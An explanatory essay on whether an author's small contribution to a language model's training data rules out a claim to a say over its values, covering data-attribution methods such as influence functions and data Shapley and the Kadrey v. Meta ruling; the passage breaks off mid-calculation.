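# Does one author's tiny contribution to an AI model rule out a say over its values?

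## What is the objection, and what claim does it answer?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from text people have written, such as books, news reports, forum posts and encyclopaedia entries. The assistants that OpenAI, Google, Meta and others offer run on such models. The companies mostly gathered the text without asking its authors, and authors have responded with lawsuits and demands for payment. Some people go further and argue that those whose work trained a model should have a say in its values.

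Suppose a company trained its model on all eleven of a novelist's books. She notices that people now ask the model whether to forgive a father or leave a husband, which her novels have been about for thirty years, and she wants a part in deciding how it answers. The company objects that it trained on millions of books and a great deal else, and that the model would be much the same without hers, so she has no basis for her demand. This objection combines a factual claim about how much one author's work changes a model with a moral claim about how much people must contribute before they earn a say, and either claim could be wrong even if the other is right.

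### How a model comes by its values

Developers build a model in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. Software cuts the training text into passages and has the model repeatedly predict the next word or word fragment. It compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right continuation slightly more likely. Training on a novel therefore makes many small changes to the same numbers that every other text changes, so the novel has no separate place in the model.

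A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because both patterns occur in its training data. In the later stages, called post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also pay people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model towards the preferred ones (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Some developers have a second model do the comparing.

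In this report, "model values" means the dispositions a model shows when it must choose, advise, refuse or judge. If one assistant helps to plan a cruel practical joke and another declines, they differ in values in this sense, whether or not a machine can care about anything. Developers set these dispositions deliberately in post-training. The novelist's books were used earlier, in pretraining, before the stage at which the company makes its explicit choices about values. Her books may still have affected the model's values, but if so, nobody at the company chose that effect.

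### A say, as distinct from payment and consent

Creators mostly ask for things other than a say, meaning a recognised part in deciding what values the developer gives the model. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) sums up their demands as three Cs: consent, credit and compensation. Consent would let the novelist veto the use of her own books, credit would acknowledge her by name, and compensation would give her money. She could have any of these without a say. If she had licensed all eleven novels at a good price, she would have given her consent and been paid, but she would still have no part in deciding what the model tells people about their fathers.

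Consent is the easiest of the three to confuse with a say, and philosophers are currently arguing about it. James McIntyre has defended a moral right to restrict AI training, partly by comparing websites to galleries that forbid photography. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, objects that this gives the right to whoever owns the gallery or the website, and that few artists can bargain with those owners. Both writers are concerned with who may keep a work out of training, and neither argument gives the novelist any standing over a model once her books are in it. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (2024), about a dataset of choral singing built for AI, objects that tools for opting in or out put the burden on each individual and offer no way to shape how the model is built or what it produces. The choral project set out to give that influence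 to the people who supplied the data.

Some contributors may want a say over a model's values rather than payment because they care how the model is used. One of the creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) said they would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on their work. Money doesn't resolve that complaint, and credit would probably make it worse. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) lists income and reputation among the reasons people write, along with advancing a cause and "making a difference". Someone who writes for the last two reasons could well care more about how the model behaves than about the licence fee. Still, explicit demands for a say in values are rare. An American artists' trade body made a similar-sounding demand for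 "creative control in AI deals", quoted in *Complete Music Update* and reported in *Dream machine* (2026), but it was talking about licensing and feared that artists would end up with "scraps".

### What proposals for control rest on

A person might claim a say over a model's values because it affects her, for example by screening her job application or answering her children's questions, or because she helped to make it. The objection that her help was tiny applies only to the second, contribution-based claim, since people can be affected by a model without having contributed to it.

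The published proposals tend to argue from both contribution and harm. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national public trust that would control access to the two kinds of data a commercial developer most needs, internet text for pretraining and human feedback for post-training. The trust would license the data in return for a share of revenue, and could also demand audits or limits on how developers release their models. The paper first argues that AI depends on humanity's shared stock of digital culture, and that the people who produced it have little power over what developers do with it. It then argues that companies keep the profits while the public bears the unemployment and the decay of online information. The trustees would answer to the public at large rather than to authors.

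Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, go further towards values. At the top of their four-tier scale of participation, citizens would define a model's objectives and ethical constraints. They give four arguments, three of which concern effects on people: democratic legitimacy, justice for groups whose outlook the data leaves out, and people's capacity to form their own view of what is true or valuable. The fourth is that communities should manage the data together because they produce it. But the right belongs to every individual and community that AI affects, so the novelist has it on the same terms as a neighbour who has never published anything. Their survey of existing projects includes two that collected outside views on how models should behave, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI and the PRISM dataset, for which 1,500 people were surveyed. They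 list the participants in these two as end users, researchers, ethicists and an international group of respondents, with no category for people who wrote the training data.

In *Collective ownership of AI* (2024), the political theorist Markus Furendal separates the backward-looking argument from contribution, which concerns how companies made the technology, from forward-looking arguments about what the technology will do to people. He thinks licensing could compensate artists whose works developers used. The rest of us produce data mostly as a by-product of living online, and any one person's share is worth practically nothing, so he suggests treating all the data together as a commons that companies have enclosed. He concludes that a commons argument shows that the companies owe fair compensation, but not that anyone else should control them. The case for control rests instead on the democratic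 idea that people should have a part in decisions that apply to them, and on the danger of concentrated private power.

If Furendal is right, contributing to a model earns the novelist money but never a say, however large her contribution. But his argument doesn't quite establish that. It starts from the complaint that companies distribute the value of AI unfairly, and money is bound to be an adequate answer to a complaint about value. The novelist's complaint is about how the model behaves, and Furendal doesn't address whether helping to make something gives you any say over how it behaves.

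So none of the three proposals bases an individual author's say on that author's own contribution. The choral project comes closest. It gives people influence because they supplied the data, but only as a group.

### The objection in premises

The company's reply to the novelist can be set out like this:

1. One work changes the model only negligibly.
2. A contribution-based claim to a say needs more than a negligible contribution.
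3. So no single author has a contribution-based claim to a say.

The conclusion still allows the novelist to claim a say as someone the model affects, and it leaves open what authors could claim as a group. The argument also has a gap, because premise 1 is about one work but the conclusion is about one author, and our novelist has written eleven books. An objector can fill the gap by saying that an author's whole output is negligible too. That is a stronger factual claim, and it must be true of every author for the conclusion to apply to every author.

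Premise 1 comes from OpenAI's response to a lawsuit. The New York Times sued the company on 27 December 2023 over the use of its articles, and OpenAI (2024) replied on 8 January in *OpenAI and journalism*. It wrote that because models learn from so much material, news as a whole is "a tiny slice of overall training data", and any single source, including the Times, is "not significant for the model's intended learning". If that is true of a newspaper with such a large archive, it seems even more true of eleven novels.

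OpenAI offered no measurement to support its claim, and as a defendant it had an obvious interest in the answer. The claim also covers only "intended" learning. In the same statement, OpenAI conceded that its models sometimes memorise and repeat text, more often when the text appears on many websites, and it classed this as a bug outside the learning it was aiming for. It also said that one purpose of its partnerships with publishers was to train on historical material that isn't publicly available. This is consistent with the claim, since many small additions can be worth having, but it suggests that "not significant" referred to any one source taken alone.

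Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said something similar on 25 September 2024 to Alex Heath of the technology site The Verge, in the interview *Why Mark Zuckerberg thinks AR glasses will replace your phone* (2024). The Verge's report, Robertson's *Mark Zuckerberg*, quotes him as saying that creators and publishers "tend to overestimate the value of their specific content". He said Meta would leave out their content if they demanded it, and that this would not "change the outcome of this stuff that much". He expected Meta to respond as it had in Canada and Australia, where it blocked news outlets over laws requiring payment for links to news. But he also expected Meta to form partnerships where content is "really important and valuable", so he wasn't claiming that everybody's work is negligible. Meta has since given a figure for the effect of a single book.

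People on the other side of the argument accept much of this. Chan and colleagues agree that an individual who threatens to withhold data has effectively no bargaining power, because a few data points probably make no significant difference to a model's performance. In *Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work has no value to AI?*, Nick Vincent proposes testing the remark by training the model without one creator's work and seeing which questions it now gets wrong and which facts it has lost. He expects the average effect on the benchmarks Meta cares about to be nearly zero, and says creators should accept this. But he disputes the unstated assumption that creators will never coordinate.

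All of these people were arguing about copyright, pay or bargaining power. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit, and Zuckerberg was explaining whom Meta would and wouldn't pay while a group of authors including Sarah Silverman was suing the company. Neither was addressing a say in a model's values, so the step from "we needn't pay you" to "you get no say" is a reconstruction of how their point would carry over. It doesn't necessarily carry over, because OpenAI's remarks about learning and Vincent's about benchmarks concern how capable the model is, and a text that matters little to a model's capability could matter more, or less, to its values.

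Premise 2 has no such public source, but a similar idea appears in philosophical work on credit. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, ask who counts as a creator of an image or text that someone makes with AI. One of their tests is to consider what the output would have looked like without a given contribution. For example, Jo paints a picture while Jake hands her the brushes. Without Jake she would have fetched them herself, so his claim to be a creator is weak. Jerome, who suggests the composition and argues about texture, has a much stronger claim.

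An objector could use this test, but it doesn't establish premise 2 on its own. Under the test, claims come in degrees, so a slight contribution gives a slight claim, and no contribution is too small to give one. Originality and control over the result also count, and the test's proponents think that people who made training data can often have strong claims. Besides, credit and money are easy to divide into small amounts. *Dream machine* describes a start-up, Musical AI, that wants to calculate how much each input contributed to an output and license accordingly. Under such a scheme, a tiny contribution would earn a tiny fee. Premise 2 needs a separate argument that a say, unlike credit or money, requires some minimum contribution.

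### Three readings of "negligible"

Much depends on what "negligible" means, and the people who make the point slide between at least three meanings.

A "tiny" contribution can mean one too small to detect, so that no test could distinguish a model trained with the novel from one trained without it. Whether the difference is detectable depends heavily on the test. Khosrowi and colleagues run into the same difficulty with images, where a contribution may matter if you compare pixel by pixel but not if you only want a roughly similar image. A broad exam in mathematics and general knowledge would be unlikely to reveal the novelist's absence, but a question about the plot of her fourth book might.

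A "tiny" contribution can mean one that is small in proportion, as in OpenAI's "tiny slice". A novel of 100,000 words in a collection of ten trillion is one part in a hundred million. We can find this share by counting words alone, and for nearly every author it will be minute. But an author's share of the text is not the same as their share of the effect on the model. Furendal mentions the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, whose images carried unusually full descriptions and gave his style an outsized influence on some image generators.

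It can also mean that the contribution is replaceable, so that without the novel the model would have learned the same things from other texts. Jake and his brushes are an example. A replaceable work need not be small. If five large newspapers all print the same agency reports, each may be a sizeable source, yet the model could lose any one of them without much change. Conversely, if a character appears only in our novelist's books and nobody else has written about them, everything the model has learned about that character comes from her, however few words were involved.

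The objection works only if "negligible" means the same thing in both premises. Premise 1 is easiest to believe when the word means small in proportion, because one author's share of the total is so small. Premise 2 is perhaps easiest to believe when it means that the work made no difference at all, since it is hard to see how someone who contributed nothing could have a claim based on contribution. Accepting the premises in these two different senses gives no reason to accept the conclusion.

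## How is one work's contribution to a model measured?

Suppose a user asks the company's model about a difficult father, and the advice reads like a scene from one of the novelist's books. The likeness doesn't show that her book produced the advice, because the model could have picked up the same attitude from many advice columns. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution finds a text that supports what a model wrote, as a footnote would, whether or not the model trained on it. Contributive attribution finds the training texts that led the model to write it. Methods for contributive attribution sometimes pick out texts whose content is unrelated to the answer, so a lack of resemblance doesn't show that her book contributed nothing.

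A claim based on contribution needs contributive attribution, which researchers usually call data attribution. This means estimating how much particular training data changed a model's behaviour. Every estimate compares the real model with one trained on different data. Nobody has that second model, and most of the work in the field is on finding ways to avoid training it.

### Leave-one-out

The plainest comparison is with a model that trained on everything except the work in question. Pick some measure of a model, and write v(S) for the score of a model that trained on the set of works S. The leave-one-out effect of work i is

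v(all works) − v(all works except i)

Anyone measuring a work's contribution to a model has to choose what to measure. It can be anything you can calculate from a finished model, such as its mark in a chemistry exam or the probability that it advises a user to forgive her father. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, argue that the value of a piece of data depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the training data.

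A work's leave-one-out effect depends on what else is in the training data. Suppose works A and B contain the same information, which adds 6 points to a model's score whether the model trains on one of them or both. Work C contains different information, which adds 3 points. A model trained on all three scores 9. Without A it still scores 9, because B is there, so A's leave-one-out effect is 0, and so is B's. Without C the score drops to 6, so C's effect is 3.

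The two zeros are correct but easy to misread. A and B each score zero because the other can replace it, but if the company dropped both, it would lose 6 of its 9 points. The three effects add up to only 3 points, so the method leaves the other 6 unattributed.

With three works, you can measure each one's contribution by training four models. Doing this for every work used to train a large language model would be far too expensive. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of pretraining in the millions of dollars. Even at one million dollars a run, measuring a million books one by one would cost a trillion dollars. A company could perhaps afford one extra run for an author who took it to court, but not for every author. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls leave-one-out retraining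 "typically computationally infeasible", and researchers have looked for ways to estimate its results without retraining.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed their method from robust statistics, which studies how much a single observation can change a result. They calculate how the finished model would change if the work counted very slightly more or less in training, then extrapolate to estimate the effect of removing it altogether, without actually doing so.

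The derivation takes a few steps. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and let the loss L(z, θ) be a number that measures how badly the model predicts training item z. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all N items as small as possible. Now give one item z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

average loss + ε L(z, θ)

The best parameters shift a little, and the size of that shift depends on ε. At a minimum the slope is zero, so at the new best parameters

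∇(average loss) + ε ∇L(z) = 0

where ∇, the gradient, lists how fast a quantity rises as you increase each parameter in turn. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives. It records how sharply the average loss curves as you move the parameters, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The result tells us how the parameters respond to the item. To get from parameters to behaviour, choose a query q and a measure f(q) of the model's response to it, for example the logarithm of the probability that the model answers the question about the father with "Yes, forgive him". The chain rule then gives the influence of item z on the response:

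−∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The ᵀ means we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. We then multiply the result by 1/N to estimate the effect of adding another copy of the item, or by −1/N to estimate the effect of removing it.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. −∇L(z) is the direction in which the novel pushes the parameters. H⁻¹ accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training data. If thousands of texts already determine how the model writes about fathers, moving the parameters would worsen its predictions on all of them, so one more novel moves them very little. The novel moves the parameters further in a direction that hardly affects predictions on other texts. ∇f(q) then picks out the part of the movement that affects this particular answer.

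So influence functions treat redundancy much as leave-one-out does. While B is in the data, counting A slightly less changes nothing, so A's influence is zero. Influence functions also give less influence to text that the model already predicts well, because its gradient is small. In the simple classifier that Koh and Liang analyse, the badly fitted examples have the most influence. If language models behave the same way, a formulaic thriller should change the parameters less than a strange and original novel of the same length, though the changes from the novel may not affect the answers anyone cares about.

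Koh and Liang could check their estimates because their models were small. They trained a simple classifier on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and chose one test image that it got wrong. They then retrained the classifier without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that error, removing one at a time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. They repeated the check on a small neural network with the 100 most influential images, but continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting from scratch, which is an easier test because the new model starts close to the old one.

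### Making the estimate affordable for a language model

The largest model in the study by Grosse and colleagues has 52 billion parameters. Its Hessian would have 52 billion rows and as many columns, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, a table no computer could store, let alone invert. Grosse and his colleagues, from the University of Toronto and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoided this problem with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). Before their study, the largest model to which anyone had applied influence functions was an image model with 300 million parameters.

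They first replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a similar matrix that behaves better in neural networks, and add a small constant along its diagonal so that it always has an inverse. They treat the layers of the network as independent of each other, which breaks the giant table into one block per layer. They also assume that, within a layer, the signals coming in are independent of the gradients coming back, which splits each block into two much smaller tables, one for the signals and one for the gradients. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the full block would have 10¹⁶ entries, while the two small tables have 10⁸ each.

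The independence assumption is crude, and the "eigenvalue correction" reduces the error it causes. The researchers take only the main directions in which the loss curves from the two small tables. They then measure how sharply the loss curves along each direction, instead of using the value that the assumption implies. They do this once per model. After that, each new query takes only some matrix multiplications, whereas older methods could need thousands of steps per query.

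The remaining term, ∇L(z), must be calculated for each training sequence, which is one of the passages that software cuts the text into. Here each sequence was 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so a novel of 100,000 words makes roughly 250 of them. Calculating gradients for the whole training collection would take as much computation as pretraining the model again. To avoid this, Grosse and colleagues first tried looking only at the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses any influence that doesn't depend on shared wording. They also tried handling many queries in a single pass over unfiltered text. Even then they searched only a fraction of the collection, typically 10 million sequences or more, and they say they probably missed some that were more influential than any they found.

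This much computation is needed to search the whole collection for the most influential text. The novelist needs scores only for her eleven books, which would make fewer than 3,000 sequences. Once a company had fitted EK-FAC to its model, scoring them against a list of questions would be a small job. The company could then compare her scores with those of a random sample of other people's sequences to find out whether hers were unusually high. The amount of computation is therefore no longer a good reason for a developer not to produce a score, though it is less certain whether the score would mean much.

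### Dividing the credit

Data valuation instead aims to divide credit for a model's performance among the people who supplied the data. Ghorbani and Zou use a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing what a group earns together. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) uses the same rule. A work's marginal contribution is how much it improves the model when added to the works already in the training data. This depends heavily on the order in which works are added, so the rule credits each work with its average marginal contribution over every possible order.

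Here are the six orders for the three works:

| Order of arrival | A earns | B earns | C earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

A's data Shapley value is 3, a third of the total, although its leave-one-out effect is 0. The general formula for work i is

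φᵢ = (1/N!) × the sum, over all N! orders, of [v(works before i, together with i) − v(works before i)]

There is an equivalent version that runs over sets of works instead of orders:

φᵢ = the sum, over every set S without i, of [v(S with i) − v(S)] / [N × C(N−1, |S|)]

Here |S| is the number of works in the set, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that can be formed from the other works. The formula averages the work's marginal contribution over all sets of each size, and then averages over the sizes. A adds 6 to an empty set. It adds 0 to B alone and 6 to C alone, for an average of 3. It adds 0 to B and C together. The average of 6, 3 and 0 is 3.

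Each row of the table adds up to 9 because each entry is the change in score when we add that work. When we sum these changes, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score of 9 minus the starting score of zero. Since every row adds up to 9, the works' average contributions across all the orders also add up to 9.

Jia and colleagues list the properties that single out this rule:

- The shares add up to the value of the whole dataset (they call this group rationality).
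- Two contributors who would add the same amount to any set of others receive the same share.
- A contributor who would add nothing to any set receives nothing.
- If we add two measures of performance together, each contributor's share of the sum is the sum of their shares under each measure.

No other rule has all four properties. Leave-one-out has the last three, although Ghorbani and Zou, who list only those three, write that it fails to satisfy their conditions. In the example it treats A and B alike, and it would give zero to a work that never added anything. It lacks the first property, since 0, 0 and 3 don't add up to 9. So the mathematical argument for Shapley over leave-one-out depends on wanting to hand out the whole total, which is an obvious goal when splitting a licence fee but less obvious for other purposes.

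Both numbers for A are correct. Leave-one-out measures what the company would lose by dropping A while keeping everything else. The Shapley value is A's share of the joint result when no work has priority over another. When a company tells an author that its model would be much the same without her book, it is making a leave-one-out claim. It could truthfully say this to both A's author and B's, even though it needed at least one of the two works.

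Jia and colleagues prove that when a learning algorithm is stable, roughly meaning that no single item can change the result by much, an equal split comes close to the true Shapley values. So if every work's contribution really were negligible, as the objector claims, every author would get a tiny, nearly equal share under the Shapley rule, and it would not follow that anyone's share was zero. Jia and colleagues add that stability is hard to prove for deep neural networks, so nobody can assume that the shares in a language model are nearly equal.

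A share can also be negative. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient records from 22 British health centres by how much each centre's data helped a program predict cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's value was noticeably below zero. Older people in the general population are more likely to get the disease, but in the Nottingham records the healthy and diagnosed patients were of similar ages. The researchers suspect that this made the program's predictions worse. They caution that data with little value in one context could be very valuable in another, and they don't propose paying people exactly according to their scores.

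The drawback is that an exact calculation needs a trained model for every possible set of works, which means 8 models for three works (counting the empty set) and over a billion for thirty. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values from a sample of random orders, and stop following an order once further additions hardly change the score. Jia and colleagues reduced the number of models further, but for a general learning algorithm their method still needs more models than there are contributors.

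In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) avoid the retraining with software that follows the parameter updates as the model trains and credits each item along the way. They report that the most efficient version adds almost nothing to the running time, and that it allowed attribution at the pretraining stage for the first time. But the score applies only to that one run. A text that came up late in the run, after the model had already learned the same thing elsewhere, would presumably get a low score, whereas the original rule averages out such effects of timing.

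The method also has practical restrictions. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the developer must have the test data ready before training starts. A company that wanted to credit authors for their effect on the model's values would have to write its questions about values in advance, and the novelist couldn't add better ones later. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) adds that the original version works only with stochastic gradient descent, the simplest rule for updating parameters, and doesn't carry over directly to Adam, which developers commonly use for language models.

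### How well the estimates hold up

Influence functions assume that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. But a large neural network has many equally good sets of parameters, and developers stop training before it reaches any minimum. Earlier researchers had found the estimates inaccurate for modern networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore checked EK-FAC against a stand-in for retraining, the proximal Bregman response function, and didn't claim to predict what retraining itself would do. To compute this function, researchers adjust the finished model to fit the item better or worse, with penalties for changing its outputs on the other training data and for moving its parameters far.

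EK-FAC agreed with the stand-in about as well as LiSSA, a far slower method, on several small networks and a language model of 810 million parameters. But the team didn't test whether the stand-in resembles a model that never trained on the item. They also expect influence functions to miss cases where training reorganises a network's internal workings as a whole. They set aside some high-scoring sequences in which nearly all the influence came from a handful of tokens, because these sequences often looked irrelevant to the query. They don't know whether those scores were errors or real effects.

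This gap is serious for the novelist, because she wants to know how the model would have turned out without her book, and the stand-in shows only how the finished model would shift if the book counted slightly less. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that an estimate of the effect of reweighting a document doesn't justify a conclusion about removing it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws a similar lesson from recent work, that researchers should state which quantity they want before choosing how to approximate it.

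Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, tested the estimates against real retraining. They removed random portions of a model's training data, 1% at a time, retrained without each portion and compared the results with the estimates. They scored each method by rank correlation, where 1 means the method put the portions in exactly the right order of effect and 0 is no better than guessing. On a small image classifier, the existing methods reached only 0.25. When the test removed examples of instructions and answers from the post-training data of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the existing methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing.

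Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, MAGIC, scored 0.96 on the image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. It calculates the same kind of influence function as the older methods, but exactly. Training is a long series of small updates, and MAGIC works backwards through all of them, from the model's answer to the weight of each training item. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. The scores suggest that influence functions are sound in principle and that the older methods failed because of their shortcuts. However, the older methods also faced a harder task than usual, because they had to predict the behaviour of one specific model rather than an average over many training runs.

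This is the best accuracy anyone has reported for a language model of that size, but it doesn't yet show much about a single novel's contribution. The Gemma-2B test concerned post-training, while the novelist's books were used in pretraining. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights of the data, and researchers have to modify many standard procedures before they do. A random 1% is also far more text than one novel, since it would amount to a million novels in a collection of ten trillion words.

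A random sample is also unlikely to expose the weakness that matters most for redundant works. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. For A and B this gives 0 + 0 = 0, when the true loss is 6. If each draw removes 1% of the data at random, A and B disappear together only about once in 10,000 draws, so a method could get this case completely wrong and still score 0.97. A novelist's eleven books are not a random sample, and neither are the 250 sequences of a single book, which share characters, places and a style. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) shows that simple influence estimates can be inaccurate for groups, because removing many items at once can change the model's parameters a lot. The paper's correction for interactions between items made the estimates more accurate in linear models.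 Adding up scores sequence by sequence could therefore understate an author's total contribution.

Another way to check the scores is to remove high-scoring documents from the training data and measure how the model changes. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and others trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents most responsible for toxic language. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

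Scores for whole documents had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the experimenters used the scores to pick out small clusters of tokens, about 2% of the total, and penalised the model for learning from them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. So EK-FAC had found tokens that contributed to toxicity, even though its document scores were a poor guide to the effect of deleting documents. A single score for a whole novel might be misleading in the same way.

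Chance adds another difficulty. A developer who trains twice on exactly the same text gets two different models, because the parameters start from random values and the order of the data varies. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of a prediction into two parts:

(prediction − average outcome)² + the variance of outcomes between training runs

Better methods can shrink the first part, but no information about the data can shrink the second. If two runs on identical text differ by more than a novel's effect, comparing one run with the novel and one without it can't reveal that effect. Ilyas and Engstrom fix every random choice so that only the data can make a difference, but the answer then holds for one specific model. Without this control, scores can be unstable. In *f-INE* (2025), reshuffling the training data changed the scores that influence functions and two related methods,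 TRAK and TracIn, gave to the same items.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, study how training data affects the whole distribution of models that training could produce. Some training examples greatly change the spread of a result without necessarily changing its average. For example, a novel might make a model's advice about fathers vary more from one training run to the next without changing the average advice. A method that tracks only the average would give that novel a score of zero. The researchers also show that influence functions can arise as a limiting case of their approach without assuming a single valley. This justifies the formula better than its original derivation did, but computing it on a large model still requires shortcuts.

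Scores depend on the model as well as the query. In the smallest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, the top sequences mostly shared words with the query, while in the largest they shared its theme. A developer therefore can't assume that measurements on a small model will hold for a large one. All four models had only been pretrained, so the scores show which texts made the model able to give a response before post-training. They don't explain why the finished assistant gives that response rather than another.

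The dependence on queries is a particular problem for values, because a disposition shows up across many situations and can't be measured with one question. For each question, MAGIC needs a separate pass back through the training run, which takes an amount of compute comparable to training itself, so a hundred questions would take about as much compute as a hundred training runs. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced the technique behind MAGIC and reported experiments on models with up to two billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

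Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes. Each pass measures a well-chosen weighted blend of many questions and is followed by a forward calculation that takes less compute. From a few of these rounds, they estimate the scores for every question. One version, MAGE, keeps the total error in the scores small, which gives priority to the questions that the training data affect most. The other, SPELL, weights every question equally and is designed to predict the effects of retraining. Each did better at its own task than existing methods, but the only language model tested had 92 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories.

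The novelist can't run any of these methods herself, because they require the model's parameters and the training data. MAGIC also requires the details of the whole training run. Wührl and colleagues describe attribution for large language models as "still largely unsolved", and note that commercial services don't disclose what they trained on. For now, only the company that denies her a say could measure her contribution, and it would choose which questions to test.

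## What happens to a model when one book is left out?

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. An expert witness for Meta reported that one book in a model's pretraining "adjusted its performance by less than 0.06% on industry standard benchmarks", which are fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. The expert called this "a meaningless change no different from noise". Vanity Fair made the figure public in an April 2025 article, which Vincent (2025) quotes in *Commenting on recent coverage of, and discussion about, Meta's arguments*.

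The 0.06% figure seems to come from a leave-one-out test, but the quoted passage omits most of what you would need to judge it, including the model, the book, the benchmarks, the amount of training and the number of runs. It's also unclear whether 0.06% is a fraction of the model's score or a number of points out of 100, and whether the score went up or down.

A novel makes up a far larger share of a short training run than of a full one. If the expert used a short run to save money, the same book would probably matter even less in a commercial model. Lucas Beyer, a machine-learning researcher, criticised the online discussion of the figure for ignoring practical points like this. His list, as reported by Vincent, includes the size of the model, the length of training, the exact benchmarks and especially the variance between experiments.

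### What the court did with the argument

American law allows some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use, which usually depends most on whether the copying damages the market for the original. The authors said Meta had deprived them of the fees they could have charged for licensing their books as training data. Meta answered in its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), filed on 17 April, that no market existed for licensing these books and none was likely to form. It argued that a market needs something of value to exchange, and that "none of Plaintiffs works has economic value, individually, as training data", according to a longer extract from the Vanity Fair article in the blog post *This Is How Meta AI Staffers Deemed More Than 7 Million Books*.

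Meta won on 25 June 2025, but not with this argument, and the 0.06% figure does not appear in the ruling. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that it didn't matter whether a licensing market existed, because the authors had no legal right to that market. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee for that copying, so if lost fees counted, the owner would always win. Meta won because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of a different harm, that Llama would flood the market with competing books. Chhabria expected authors with better evidence to win often.

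He came closest to addressing the value of a single book when he dismissed Meta's warning that a defeat would halt the development of language models. Even if one book is worth too little to justify negotiating over, he wrote, developers would presumably still want to license large numbers of books at once. He didn't decide whether one book is worth that little.

Other parts of the ruling fit badly with the claim that a book has no value. One Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". The company discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but gave up partly because individual authors held most of the rights and no organisation licensed them collectively. Meta also had to justify copying whole books, and Chhabria accepted that this was reasonable because a whole book does more to train a model than half of it would. That can't be true if a whole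 book does nothing. Meta can hold both positions only if each book adds a very small amount, and hundreds of thousands of books together add enough to be worth having.

### How much a change within noise can show

If the scores of models trained on identical text typically differ by about 0.06%, a difference of that size between a model trained with the book and one trained without it could be chance. So the expert's result limits how large the book's effect could be, but doesn't show that the effect is zero. The limit is only approximate, because chance can also hide part of a real effect. If the expert compared a single pair of runs, an unlucky run could have made a real gain of 0.1% look like 0.05%.

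To see how high this ceiling is, suppose that a library of 200,000 books raises a model's benchmark score by 5%. The 5% is an invented figure, but the number of books is about right for Books3, a pirated collection that Meta used for early versions of Llama. The average book then adds

5% ÷ 200,000 = 0.000025%

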